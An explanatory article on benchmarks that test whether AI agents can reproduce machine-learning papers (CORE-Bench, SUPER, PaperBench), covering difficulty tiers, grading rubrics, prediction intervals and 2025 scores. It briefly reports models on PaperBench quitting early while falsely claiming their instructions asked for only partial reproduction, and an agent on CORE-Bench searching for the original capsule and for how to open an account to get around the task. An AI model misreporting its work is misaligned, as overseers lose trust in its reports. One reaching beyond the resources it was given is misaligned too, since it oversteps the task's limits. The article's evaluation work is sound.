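# Can AI agents reproduce machine-learning papers? Reproduction benchmarks and their difficulty tiers

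## What it takes to reproduce a machine-learning paper

Reproduction benchmarks give an AI system a published machine-learning paper and test whether it can obtain the reported results. Some include the authors' code and others withhold it. Many group their tasks into tiers by intended difficulty, and the tiers usually differ in how much of the work is already done for the system. Researchers have been publishing these benchmarks since 2024, partly to find out whether AI can check published science and how close it is to doing machine-learning research itself.

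A typical machine-learning paper proposes a way to train a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on example data. The authors then test the trained model on data it has not seen and report a score. *Reproduction* means obtaining results consistent with the reported ones, by any method. *Re-running* means doing this with the authors' released code and data. *Re-implementation* means writing new code from the paper's description. The code, data and trained weights that authors release with a paper are its *artifacts*.

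### From the PDF to a matching number

In an invented paper, researchers train a small neural network to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones in photographs, and report that it labels 91.4% of the test photographs correctly. The paper names a public collection of photographs, describes the network layer by layer and lists the main training settings. Reproducing the 91.4% takes six steps: reading the method, finding or writing the code, installing the software it needs, getting the data and any trained weights, training or evaluating the model, and comparing the result with the published one.

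Understanding a paper well enough to implement it can take several readings. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) recorded how many times he read each of 255 papers before he had fully implemented the algorithm, bugs aside. Some papers needed six or more readings, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one. He did not log why attempts failed, but the causes he later recalled were ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose gradients he had to derive himself, and small unstated settings that made a big difference.

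Anyone reproducing a paper first has to find its code, if the authors released any. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI studies, looking for code first in the article, then through web searches, then on the authors' own pages. In five cases the authors had shared code for their method but not for their experiments, and in three it was unclear which version of the code had produced the results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found code, data and weights together for only a third of the papers it classified from NeurIPS 2025.

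Research code also relies on libraries, packages of ready-made functions that change from release to release, and the leaf paper does not name the version its authors used. The library may have since changed its default way of setting the initial weights, and the paper does not mention initialisation because its authors simply used the default. *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (2018), a report on a reproduction attempt that fell short of the published accuracy, puts reliance on such defaults first in its list of problems common to deep-learning papers.

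A wrong version sometimes has the decency to crash. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark for re-running released code, describe an AI system that installed version 0.14.4 of a package when the paper's script relied on a component that only version 0.6 supported. The system realised it might need an older release but did not find the right one before its budget ran out. Authors can write their list of libraries to a file with one command. Yet Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, found the two standard files for this in only 39.2% of the code repositories from the 2024 ICML conference, although 95% had a README. (Their figure misses projects that list dependencies in other files.)

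The leaf photographs are public, but the authors cropped each one to the leaf and removed the blurred ones before training, without reporting either step. Anyone who starts from the public collection is therefore training on harder pictures. Gundersen and colleagues often met similar problems in the 22 studies they tried to reproduce. In five cases, the dataset they found online did not match the one specified in the article. In four, the authors had not shared their preprocessed data, and in four, they had not described how they split the data into training and test sets. Released weights would let a reproducer skip training, but the evaluation would still need the unreported crop.

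Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, and a number called the *seed* fixes them. The leaf paper gives no seed. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an extreme case in which 16 runs of a small classifier called LeNet5, with identical settings but different seeds, ranged in accuracy from 8.6% to 99.0%. The lowest run appears to have learned nothing, so it is a poor guide to ordinary variation. Still, Siegel and colleagues rejected one paper's code from their benchmark after two runs gave 0.42 and 0.78 for the same probability.

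Even with a fixed random seed, a program's results can change with the hardware and software it runs on. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) modified three small deep-learning programs to run without randomness and ran each five times on 13 kinds of hardware with four software set-ups. The accuracy of two of the programs still varied by more than 6%. Part of this variation came from a bug in an NVIDIA library. NVIDIA had fixed the bug in June 2021, but a software package that the TensorFlow team released in July 2022 still contained it.

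Now suppose the reproducer's leaf classifier reaches 88.7%. The missing 2.7 points could come from the crop, the seed or the changed default, and with no error message, the reproducer can't tell which from the number alone. The reproducer can ask the authors for help. Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. That gap probably overstates how much a reply helps, since authors who answer their email may also write clearer papers. Raff also suggested that a reply could simply keep the reproducer motivated.

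### A warning about "replication"

Sources define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. Some treat them as synonyms. Others use "reproducibility" for regenerating results from the original data and code and "replicability" for reaching similar findings with new data, and a third group reverses the two meanings. Desai and colleagues, who describe these differences, cite a 2021 review of 34 definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. In 2020 it swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", as recorded in its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so the same word can have opposite meanings on badges from 2019 and 2021.

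Raff called his 2019 work a study of "independent reproducibility", but Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) classified the same study as "replicability" in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*. In *PaperBench*, a benchmark from OpenAI, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) call re-implementation "replication" and use "reproduction" for running the finished code on a clean machine. Because the terms vary, readers need to check whether a benchmark gave the AI system the authors' code.

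### Agents and how benchmarks grade them

The benchmarks test *agents*, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next step, until it decides to stop or exhausts its budget. The software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory is called the *scaffold* or harness. A score measures the model and scaffold together, so the same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold.

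A *rubric* is a list of grading criteria, often arranged as a weighted tree, that gives partial credit. For the leaf paper, it might award one point for correct code, one for a completed training run and two for a matching accuracy, so an agent that met every criterion except the accuracy would get 50%. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt with a long rubric, so many benchmarks use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the agent's work. RECLAIM calls its judge an auditor.

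*Tolerance* is how far a reproduced number may lie from the reference value and still count as a match. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one further run should fall. The usual formula for *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* is *m* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*), where *t* is about 4.30 for three runs. If three runs of the leaf paper's code gave 91.0%, 91.4% and 91.9%, the interval would be about 89.2% to 93.7%, and the reproducer's 88.7% would narrowly fail. It would easily pass under the rule Raff used as a last resort, which accepted anything within 10% of the published figure.

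*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt at every task succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Agents gain less from retrying than this formula predicts, because they tend to fail on the same tasks each time. The best agent that Siegel and colleagues tested in 2024 had a pass@1 of 22.2% on their hardest tasks and a pass@3 of 31.1%, while the formula gives 53%.

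### How often people succeed

Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. A claimed speed-up only had to be within the same order of magnitude, and where a paper ranked its method against others, 90% of the rankings had to agree. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. The year of publication made no significant difference.

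This record comes from one man, who chose papers that interested him. Many of them covered well-known algorithms that were also explained in lecture notes. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster. One success took four and a half years of on-and-off effort, so some of the 93 failures might have succeeded if he had kept trying. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

Papers can be hard to reproduce even with the code. The machine-learning reproducibility challenges invite independent researchers to reproduce papers from leading venues. Siegel and colleagues found that participants in the 2022 round could completely reproduce 18 of 28 papers that had both code and data. In six cases, participants fell short even after talking to the original authors. The 64% success rate is almost the same as Raff's, but this looks like a coincidence, since the participants had code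 to start from while Siegel and colleagues counted only complete reproductions.

Gundersen and colleagues offer a better comparison of the two routes, because they applied one procedure to both. They picked 30 highly cited studies, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and allowed up to 40 hours for each of the rest. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven studies that shared code and data (86%) and five of the fifteen that shared only data (33%). With so few studies, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is wide. Lack of time explains some of the gap, since the team ran out of it in 12 of the 22 attempts, mostly where it had to write the code itself. Raff found no significant link between code release and his success, but he never used the released code, so his result conflicts with theirs less than it seems to.

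For these reasons, an agent may not be able to score 100%. If the leaf paper omits the crop, an agent can try likely preprocessing steps until its result matches, but then it is fitting the answer more than following the paper. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to score 100% on PaperBench, because they found that code often incomplete or buggy. The machine-learning PhDs they recruited reached 41.4% on a three-paper subset. To try to make higher scores possible, PaperBench gives agents an addendum of clarifications from each paper's authors. Siegel and colleagues went further and included only papers whose code they had already run successfully, so a score near 100% is achievable.

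The highest achievable score on a benchmark depends on how its builders chose their papers, so 40% on one benchmark may be closer to the maximum than 60% on another. The human rates do not mark the maximum, because they reflect what people managed in the hours they were willing to spend, and an agent may be able to make many more attempts.

### Why measure it

One reason is the state of the literature just described. Siegel and colleagues expect a capable agent to help authors test their own work before publication, and to help conference organisers and journal editors assess submissions, which now takes experts hours per paper.

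The other reason is to track how much AI research AI systems can do. A system that re-implements new methods unaided could speed up work on its own successors, and Starace and colleagues worry that progress might then leave too little time to assess the risks. They propose PaperBench as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out the dangerous capabilities these companies watch for. The question was less hypothetical by 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that the companies' researchers increasingly have agents run experiments but still judge for themselves which results to trust.

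Siegel and colleagues call reproduction a necessary step towards agents that do original research, but it is far from sufficient. The agent gets a question that someone else found worth asking, a method that apparently works and, in many benchmarks, a fixed result to aim for. A researcher starting a new project has to find the question and the method without knowing what the result should be.

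## Re-running released code: the easy, medium and hard tiers of 2024

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues at Princeton released in September 2024, tests only re-running. The agent has to answer questions about the output of a published paper's code. Each paper has an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differ in how much of the work the agent has to do. Its creators have since declared the benchmark solved on their *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, but the 2024 scores still show which parts of the task early agents failed at.

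### Choosing 90 papers

Writing an answer key for such a benchmark requires reproducing every paper in it, and checking a single paper from an ordinary repository can take a few hours. Siegel and colleagues avoided most of this work by taking their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code as *capsules*. A capsule packages the code and data with the software environment they need, so a visitor can re-run the code by clicking a button.

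The team collected the details of all 5,090 capsules on the site and applied ten criteria. A capsule had to belong to a publicly accessible paper, come from computer science, medicine or social science, use Python or R, and include a README file describing the code. It had to run from a fairly simple command, finish in under 45 minutes and take up less than 10 GB. Its results had to have clear labels, such as figure numbers or file names, and vary little from run to run, and the team had to be able to reproduce them on a local machine.

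CORE-Bench draws on 90 papers, with 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Among CodeOcean's capsules in Python or R, 1,259 are from computer science, 270 from social science and 128 from medicine, but the team wanted similar numbers from each field. CORE-Bench is not strictly a machine-learning benchmark, because most of its papers come from outside computer science and a computer-science capsule doesn't have to train a model.

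For each paper, the team wrote between one and eight questions about the output of a successful run, 181 in all. For example, an agent may have to report a neural network's test accuracy after its tenth pass through the training data, or the correlation between two quantities in a plot of kitchen air quality. Every paper has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing. The team used 45 of the papers to develop its own agent and kept the other 45 for testing.

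### Three versions of the same paper

Each of the 90 papers appears in all three tiers, which makes 270 tasks. The three tasks for each paper have the same questions and differ only in the material the agent receives.

| Tier | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | The code and data, a Dockerfile, and written instructions for using it | Run the Docker command, then find the answers |
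| Hard | The code and data, and the README, but no Dockerfile | Install the libraries, work out the right command and run it, then find the answers |

A *Dockerfile* contains the instructions that a program called Docker follows to build an isolated environment with the necessary software. On Medium, one command usually installs everything and runs the code. On Hard, the agent also lacks the capsule's run file, which contains the exact command. The task prompt instead describes in plain English what to run, so the team accepted only capsules with simple commands.

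For the invented leaf paper, an agent on Easy would look through the results folder for the file that contains 91.4%. On Medium, it would run the Docker command, wait for training to finish and then look for the same file. On Hard, it would first have to work out which libraries and versions the code needs, and the README may not list them.

Each paper appears in all three tiers with the same questions, so a lower score on a harder tier suggests that agents struggle with the step that tier adds. RECLAIM's tiers contain different papers, sorted by what their authors released, so a lower score on a harder tier could also come from longer code or messier figures.

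No tier tests whether an agent can implement a method from the text of a paper, because the code is already written. An agent could answer every question without understanding what the code is for. Siegel and colleagues took the reference answers from their own runs rather than from the published papers, so an agent that matches their run passes even if the paper prints a different number.

### How wide is a 95% prediction interval?

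An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. The average paper has two questions, so this rule usually makes passing only a little harder, but it has a large effect on the longest tasks. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would pass about 43% of the tasks with eight questions.

The 95% prediction interval from the team's three manual runs matters for only 17 of the 181 questions, because the answers to the other 164 do not depend on chance. Siegel and colleagues do not give a formula for the interval, but they cite *Prediction Interval* (Spence and Stanley, 2016), which derives one for comparing an original study with a repeat of it.

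The interval allows for uncertainty in the mean of the manual runs and for variation in the agent's single run. With three manual runs, it extends 4.97 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92%. The mean is 91% and the standard deviation is one percentage point, so the grader would accept anything from about 86.0% to 96.0%, a ten-point window from results that differed by at most two points. The window is wide mostly because three runs give a poor estimate of how much a program's results vary. Ten runs with the same mean and standard deviation would narrow it to between 88.6% and 93.4%.

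A 95% *confidence* interval from the original three runs would also be narrower, at 88.5% to 93.5%, but it would be unsuitable because it estimates where the average of very many runs lies, and grading requires a range for one more run. Spence and Stanley compared prediction and confidence intervals by simulating 50,000 pairs of studies, with 50 people in the original and 100 in the repeat. The prediction interval contained the repeat's mean 95.2% of the time, and the confidence interval contained it 89.7% of the time.

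Such a wide window lets some mistakes through. In the example, an agent that used a wrong setting and lost four points of accuracy would still pass. To limit this problem, the team rejected capsules whose results varied a lot.

The prediction interval can also be too strict. Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024) point out in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* that the method assumes both samples come from the same population and allows only for sampling error. An agent on the Hard tier picks its own library versions, and a different version can shift a result by more than sampling error would, even if the agent has acted reasonably.

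The standard deviation is zero for the 164 fixed answers, so the interval has no width and small differences in format can decide the grade. The Inspect Evals version of CORE-Bench, a later reimplementation, changed the grading to ignore trailing punctuation and round the agent's number to the precision of the reference value.

### The 2024 scores

Siegel and colleagues tested two agents. The first was AutoGPT, a popular general-purpose agent, to which they added a tool for asking a vision model about images. The second was CORE-Agent, their own adaptation of AutoGPT. It checks that it has written its answer file in the right format, and its prompt includes a few tips for each tier, such as working out which libraries the code needs before running anything. The team wrote these tips after studying AutoGPT's failures on the development papers. They also built an agent from scratch, but according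 to their announcement, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), adapting AutoGPT took far less time and produced a stronger agent.

Both agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, with limits of $4 and two hours per task. The table shows the percentage of the 45 test papers for which the agent answered every question correctly.

| Agent and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
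|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 44.4 | 32.6 | 16.3 |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6 | 37.8 | 6.7 |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 8.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The CORE-Agent figures are averages over three runs, and the AutoGPT figures come from a single run. (The paper also gives 60.6% for the best Easy score, but three runs of 45 tasks cannot produce that number, so it is probably a misprint.)

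On Easy, the best agent failed on 40% of the papers even though it was given the finished output. It did almost as well on Medium, where it had to run a prepared Docker command, succeeding in 78 of 135 attempts compared with 81 on Easy. On Hard, without the Dockerfile, its success rate fell another 36 percentage points, to 21.5%. If the agent was equally good at finding answers on Medium and Hard, it got the code running on Hard for about 37% of the papers it could otherwise have handled (21.5 divided by 57.8).

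That estimate is rough because the tiers differ in more than the material supplied. CORE-Agent receives different advice on each tier. The $4 budget also covers every step, so money spent installing libraries leaves less for reading the output. With GPT-4o, the average cost rose from $0.64 on Easy to $1.20 on Medium and $2.96 on Hard.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found 15 errors in the Hard tier, including wrong reference answers and tasks that no agent could solve, as well as 20 tasks with shortcuts to the answer. Because the three tiers share their questions, a wrong reference answer should lower their scores about equally, so it distorts the scores themselves more than the differences between tiers. The shortcuts probably mattered little in 2024, when agents rarely got far enough to use them.

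AutoGPT with GPT-4o succeeded on 17 papers on Medium and 16 on Easy. The advice made a much larger difference, raising the Easy score with GPT-4o-mini from 8.9% to 44.4%. No Easy task involves running research code, and much of AutoGPT's trouble was more basic, as it sometimes failed to create the answer file or mislabelled the answers. Its low Easy scores therefore reflect the scaffold as well as the model's ability to read results.

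Even the best agent, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o, was unreliable. It solved only four of the 45 Hard papers in all three of its runs, fewer than a third of the papers it solved at least once.

### Where the agents went wrong

On the Easy tier, CORE-Agent did well when the code wrote all its output to one file or to the terminal. It struggled when the results folder held many files. For one paper, the answer was a *p*-value (a measure of statistical significance) in appendix figure A17. The agent listed the folder's contents but passed only Figures 2 and 3 to the vision model. That model could not find the value and inferred from some error bars that the result was not significant, and the agent reported "> 0.05".

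Questions about figures were generally harder than questions about text. On the Easy tier, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of the text questions and 59% of the figure questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 82% and 38%, so using the weaker model reduced accuracy much more on figures than on text. An agent has to find the right figure before it can read it, and these percentages don't show which step failed.

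Siegel and colleagues also found that agents did much better on Python papers than on R papers. They attribute this to many R capsules producing a whole manuscript as a PDF, which the agent has to search for the answer, and to R packages sometimes taking much longer to install. The subject of the paper may also explain some of the difference. The computer-science papers mostly use Python, and about two thirds of them have only text questions, while most of the medical and social-science papers have only vision questions. The benchmark wasn't designed to separate these effects, and its 45 test papers are probably too few to do so.

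Medium should be little harder than Easy for an agent that follows the instructions, but weaker models often didn't follow them. In one run, GPT-4o-mini read the file with instructions to use Docker, then began installing the libraries by hand. It fixed one missing package after another for more than 60 steps, until it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This may be why CORE-Agent's score fell 12 points from Easy to Medium with GPT-4o-mini but only two with GPT-4o.

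The hard tier also required agents to install the right libraries. Agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they reached the $4 limit. When the team raised the limit to $10 on the development papers, GPT-4o's score rose from 26% to 31%, or about two more papers, and GPT-4o-mini's did not change. When CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved a task, it usually did so quickly, at an average cost of $0.54, compared with $2.59 for its failures. An agent that had not found the right version of a library after a few attempts rarely found it later.

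One agent, unable to find a list of the required libraries, searched the web for the paper's capsule on CodeOcean and then for instructions on creating an account there. It got no further because the site needs JavaScript, which the agent's browsing tool could not run. The team blocked CodeOcean in the released version of the test software.

### SUPER and the less tidy repositories

Researchers who publish on CodeOcean have already prepared their code for strangers to run, but most research code gets no such preparation. Bogin and colleagues (2024) looked for more typical code for *SUPER*, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in the same month. They took 45 repositories from Papers With Code, a database that links papers to their code, and included only papers that work with text. The median repository had 14 stars on GitHub, a rough measure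 of popularity, compared with 12,557 for SWE-bench, a well-known test of fixing software bugs.

Each SUPER task asks the agent to run one experiment from the repository and report the results. Where possible, Bogin and colleagues specified a dataset or model that the documentation does not cover, so the agent has to adapt the code. To limit computing, they made every task run without a graphics processor (GPU) in ten minutes or less, and some tasks use only the first ten examples of a dataset. As a result, the numbers usually can't be compared with any in the paper. SUPER tests whether an agent can operate someone else's research code, which only partly overlaps with re-running a published result.

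The team hired freelance programmers with machine-learning experience to produce the reference answers, paying them $30 to $40 an hour, normally for up to four hours per task. It paid $6,580 for 50 solutions and kept 45. Whenever a programmer had to decide something the task left open, such as an unstated setting, the team added that decision to the task description. This makes the grading fair, since two agents that do the work correctly will get the same numbers. It also removes one of the main difficulties in reproducing a real paper, which is that some settings are never stated.

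SUPER has three sets of problems. The *Expert* set has the 45 complete tasks, and the *Masked* set has 152 smaller problems cut from them. To make a Masked problem, the team took a programmer's finished notebook and removed the blocks of code that dealt with one difficulty, such as a clash between library versions. They then ran the blocks that did not depend on the missing ones, and the agent had to continue from there. Much like CORE-Bench's tiers, the two sets use the same repositories, but the Masked problems leave the agent less to do.

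GPT-4o wrote the 604 tasks in the *Auto* set from the README files of other repositories. The team checked a sample of 100 and found that 81 were feasible. These tasks have no reference answers, so the grader checks only whether the requested script ran for at least ten seconds without an error. On Masked problems, where the right answers are known, this check agreed with the real grade 69% of the time. An Auto score is therefore useful for developing an agent but a poor guide to how it would do on the Expert set. *AstaBench* (2025), a larger collection of tests for research agents, uses Expert tasks for the test and a selection of Auto tasks for development.

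SWE-Agent, an agent designed to fix software bugs, had the best score on the Expert set, 16.3%, running on GPT-4o. With the same model, it scored 46.1% on the Masked set. On the 250 Auto tasks that Bogin and colleagues tried, their own agent, ReAct-SUPER, did best with 18.8%. SUPER gives partial credit for each value that is correct to within 0.01, while on CORE-Bench's Hard tier one wrong answer fails the whole task. The 16.3% on SUPER is therefore not comparable with the 21.5% on CORE-Bench's Hard tier.

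The gap between the Expert and Masked scores is about what one would expect if errors accumulate over a long task. Each Expert task yielded 3.4 Masked problems on average. An agent that had to solve that many in a row, with an independent 46.1% chance on each, would finish about 7% of the tasks. SWE-Agent's Expert score of 16.3% is higher, perhaps because some repositories are easy throughout and because the score includes partial credit.

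SUPER also records *landmarks*, outputs that show the agent has reached a certain stage, such as a message that training has finished. On the Masked set, SWE-Agent with GPT-4o reached 74.9% of the landmarks but got only 46.1% of the answers right. Code run with the wrong settings can finish without an error and still produce a wrong number, which an agent will report if it stops once the script finishes.

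Bogin and colleagues sorted the Masked problems by kind of difficulty. Agents solved 73% of the problems that required making GPU code run on a CPU, 61% of those with a runtime error or similar bug, and 54% of those with library conflicts. They did worse at configuring an experiment (38%) and worst at loading and preparing data (27%). In the easier categories, the agent usually has an error message to work from, but to load a new dataset it has to read the repository and work out how the code expects its input. The agents often skipped this and made up options that the scripts did not have.

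Library problems were the main obstacle on CORE-Bench's Hard tier but among the easier problems in SUPER. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A CORE-Bench capsule already contains its data and needs no new settings, so most of what can go wrong before the code runs is installation. An agent facing a library conflict in SUPER's Masked set also starts with part of the work done and a description of what is missing, while an agent on the Hard tier has to build the whole environment.

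### What a benchmark of working code leaves out

Both benchmarks exclude code that their builders could not get to run. For CORE-Bench this was deliberate, because if every paper is reproducible, a failure should be the agent's fault. But it also makes the benchmark's papers unusually easy to reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes the use of CodeOcean as a clear selection bias towards projects that are already reproducible.

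A score on CORE-Bench is therefore a poor guide to how much of the published literature an agent could re-run. Siegel and colleagues cite McCullough, McGeary and Harrison (2006), who analysed more than 150 economics papers with data and code and could reproduce fewer than 15. An agent that only re-ran the supplied material would score poorly on that collection.

The selection also makes the Hard tier easier than it looks. Removing the Dockerfile hides the list of libraries, but someone has already tidied the code until it ran on another machine with a simple command. CORE-Bench limits running time to 45 minutes and SUPER to ten, so neither benchmark includes the long training runs behind many machine-learning results.

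One of the main uses Siegel and colleagues have in mind is checking papers submitted to journals and conferences. A reviewer's agent has to be able to report that a paper does not reproduce, and to tell a broken paper from its own failure to install the right library, even though a failed run can look the same in both cases. This is another gap in CORE-Bench. The right answer is always a value from a successful run, so an agent never gets credit for concluding that the code doesn't work. Siegel and colleagues saw no need for irreproducible papers because they were testing whether agents could run the code, not whether the papers were correct. REPRO-Bench, a social-science benchmark that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* contrasts with CORE-Bench, does require agents to rate how well a paper's main findings reproduce, on a scale from 1 to 4.

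## Rebuilding a paper from its PDF: PaperBench and its successors, 2025 to 2026

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests re-implementation by giving the agent a paper and forbidding it to look at the authors' code. CORE-Bench and SUPER instead provide code that someone has already got working. Salunkhe and colleagues place PaperBench at the opposite extreme from CORE-Bench. PaperBench has no easy, medium or hard tier. It instead gives separate scores for whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran and whether the results matched the paper. These scores measure the gap between reading a paper and running its experiments.

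### From the paper to one script

Starace and colleagues chose 20 Oral or Spotlight papers from the 2024 ICML conference. They used GPT-4o to screen out papers that were purely theoretical, needed more than one machine, collected data from people, relied on closed models such as GPT-4 or gave too little detail. The screening also removed papers whose authors mostly worked for companies or in countries that made collaboration unlikely. The team then approached 42 authors before 20 agreed to help. The chosen papers are therefore probably clearer than most, and their authors were willing to answer questions about them.

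The agent receives each paper as a PDF and a Markdown file, along with an addendum in which the authors clarify details and mark some parts as out of scope. For the invented paper on plant disease, the addendum might mention the unreported crop. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to decide which results matter.

The agent may search the web, but each paper has a list of banned sites, which includes the authors' repository and any reimplementation. The team searched the agents' logs for the banned addresses and checked the hits by hand. It found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

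In the 2025 tests, each agent had up to 12 hours and one A10 GPU. It had to submit a folder of code with a script called reproduce.sh that runs every experiment. The team then copied the folder to a clean machine and ran the script, so results from the agent's own session counted only if the script produced them again. Each script could run for up to 12 hours, but the average one finished in five and a half minutes, which is hardly enough to repeat the experiments in most of these papers.

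### How 8,316 checks become one score

Two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree whose top item is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The branches divide this into methods and experiments until an expert who knows the paper could check each final item, or *leaf*, in under 15 minutes. One leaf for a reinforcement-learning paper requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into one of 32 bins. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, and the judge marks each one pass or fail.

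Each item in the tree has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings, regardless of difficulty. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …). The score at the top of the tree is the *replication score*.

A small rubric for the plant-disease paper might have one branch for the main accuracy result, weighted 3, and another for a comparison with a simpler classifier, weighted 1.

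| Branch | Leaf | Weight within branch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result (weight 3) | The code defines the network as described | 2 | Pass |
| Main result | The script trains and tests the network | 1 | Pass |
| Main result | The accuracy is about 91.4% | 1 | Fail |
| Comparison (weight 1) | The code defines the simpler classifier | 1 | Pass |
| Comparison | The script trains and tests the classifier | 1 | Fail |
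| Comparison | The network beats the classifier | 2 | Fail |

The main result scores 3/4, or 75%, and the comparison scores 1/4, or 25%. The replication score is (3 × 75% + 1 × 25%) / 4 = 62.5%, even though the agent matched neither of the paper's results.

A branch's weight doesn't depend on how many leaves it has. One of the 20 papers, on neural networks for physics problems, has 1,963 leaves, almost a quarter of the total, while another has 69. Each paper still counts for a twentieth of the benchmark score.

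Each rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and the team found it hard to train other people to write them well. Language models could summarise the papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish. The work involved limits the number of papers and makes it hard to replace old ones, and later projects have looked for methods that take less work (Replica, from summer 2026, uses automatic rubrics). The weights also remain subjective after an author approves them. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same paper would be equally valid, and a different rubric could give the same attempt a different score.

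### Writing code, running it and matching the result

PaperBench has three kinds of leaf.

| Kind of leaf | What the judge checks | Number of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | The source code appears to implement a requirement correctly | 3,674 |
| Execution | The script has successfully run a particular step | 4,076 |
| Result Match | The output agrees with a result in the paper | 566 |

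A result leaf can require a pattern instead of an exact number. For example, the output for one leaf must show that removing a component lowers the average score in every set-up tested.

Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds of leaf to the result leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. An agent that matches every result has reproduced the paper, but with result leaves alone, every agent they tested would have scored close to zero.

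The table gives the 2025 scores in per cent. BasicAgent and IterativeAgent are scaffolds the team built. The last row is based on only three papers.

| Agent or group | Code written | Code executed | Result matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 16.1 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
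| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| Best attempts by PhDs, 48 hours | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

The headline result was 21.0%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent. Its scores for the individual papers average 19.8%, so one of the two figures is slightly off. The other four models in that test, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, scored between 2.6% and 6.0%.

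Claude passed more than a third of the code leaves by weight but under 2% of the execution leaves. Some of this gap may come from carelessly omitting reproduce.sh, since a submission without it automatically fails every execution and result leaf. Mistakes in the code may also contribute, because the judge marks code leaves by reading the code, and code that reads well can still crash. The scores for each leaf type therefore show where attempts stopped earning credit, which may be later than the original mistake.

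The table also shows a weakness of partial credit: an agent can earn a substantial score without reproducing any results. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% overall with IterativeAgent but 0.0% for matching results, so the overall score does not mean that it reproduced a quarter of the papers. The three type scores combine to 24.4% only if the code leaves carry slightly more than half of the total weight. This is an estimate, since the weights vary from paper to paper, but it suggests that an agent could score about 50% with flawless code that it never ran.

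### What o1 did with more time

BasicAgent lets the model end the task at any time. Every model except Claude often stopped early, reporting either that it had finished or that it had met a problem it could not solve. Many justified stopping by falsely claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction.

The team built IterativeAgent to prevent this. It removes the option to end the task early and prompts the model to take only the next step each time. With this scaffold, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because the scaffold changed the prompts as well as the working time, the change in time may not be the only cause of o1's improvement. The fall in Claude's score suggests the prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

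All of o1's improvement came from the code leaves, where its score more than doubled. Its execution score fell slightly, so the agent seems to have spent the extra hours writing more code without getting more of it to run. Tripling the limit to 36 hours added only 1.6 points overall. o1 earned most of its score in the 36-hour run during the first hour.

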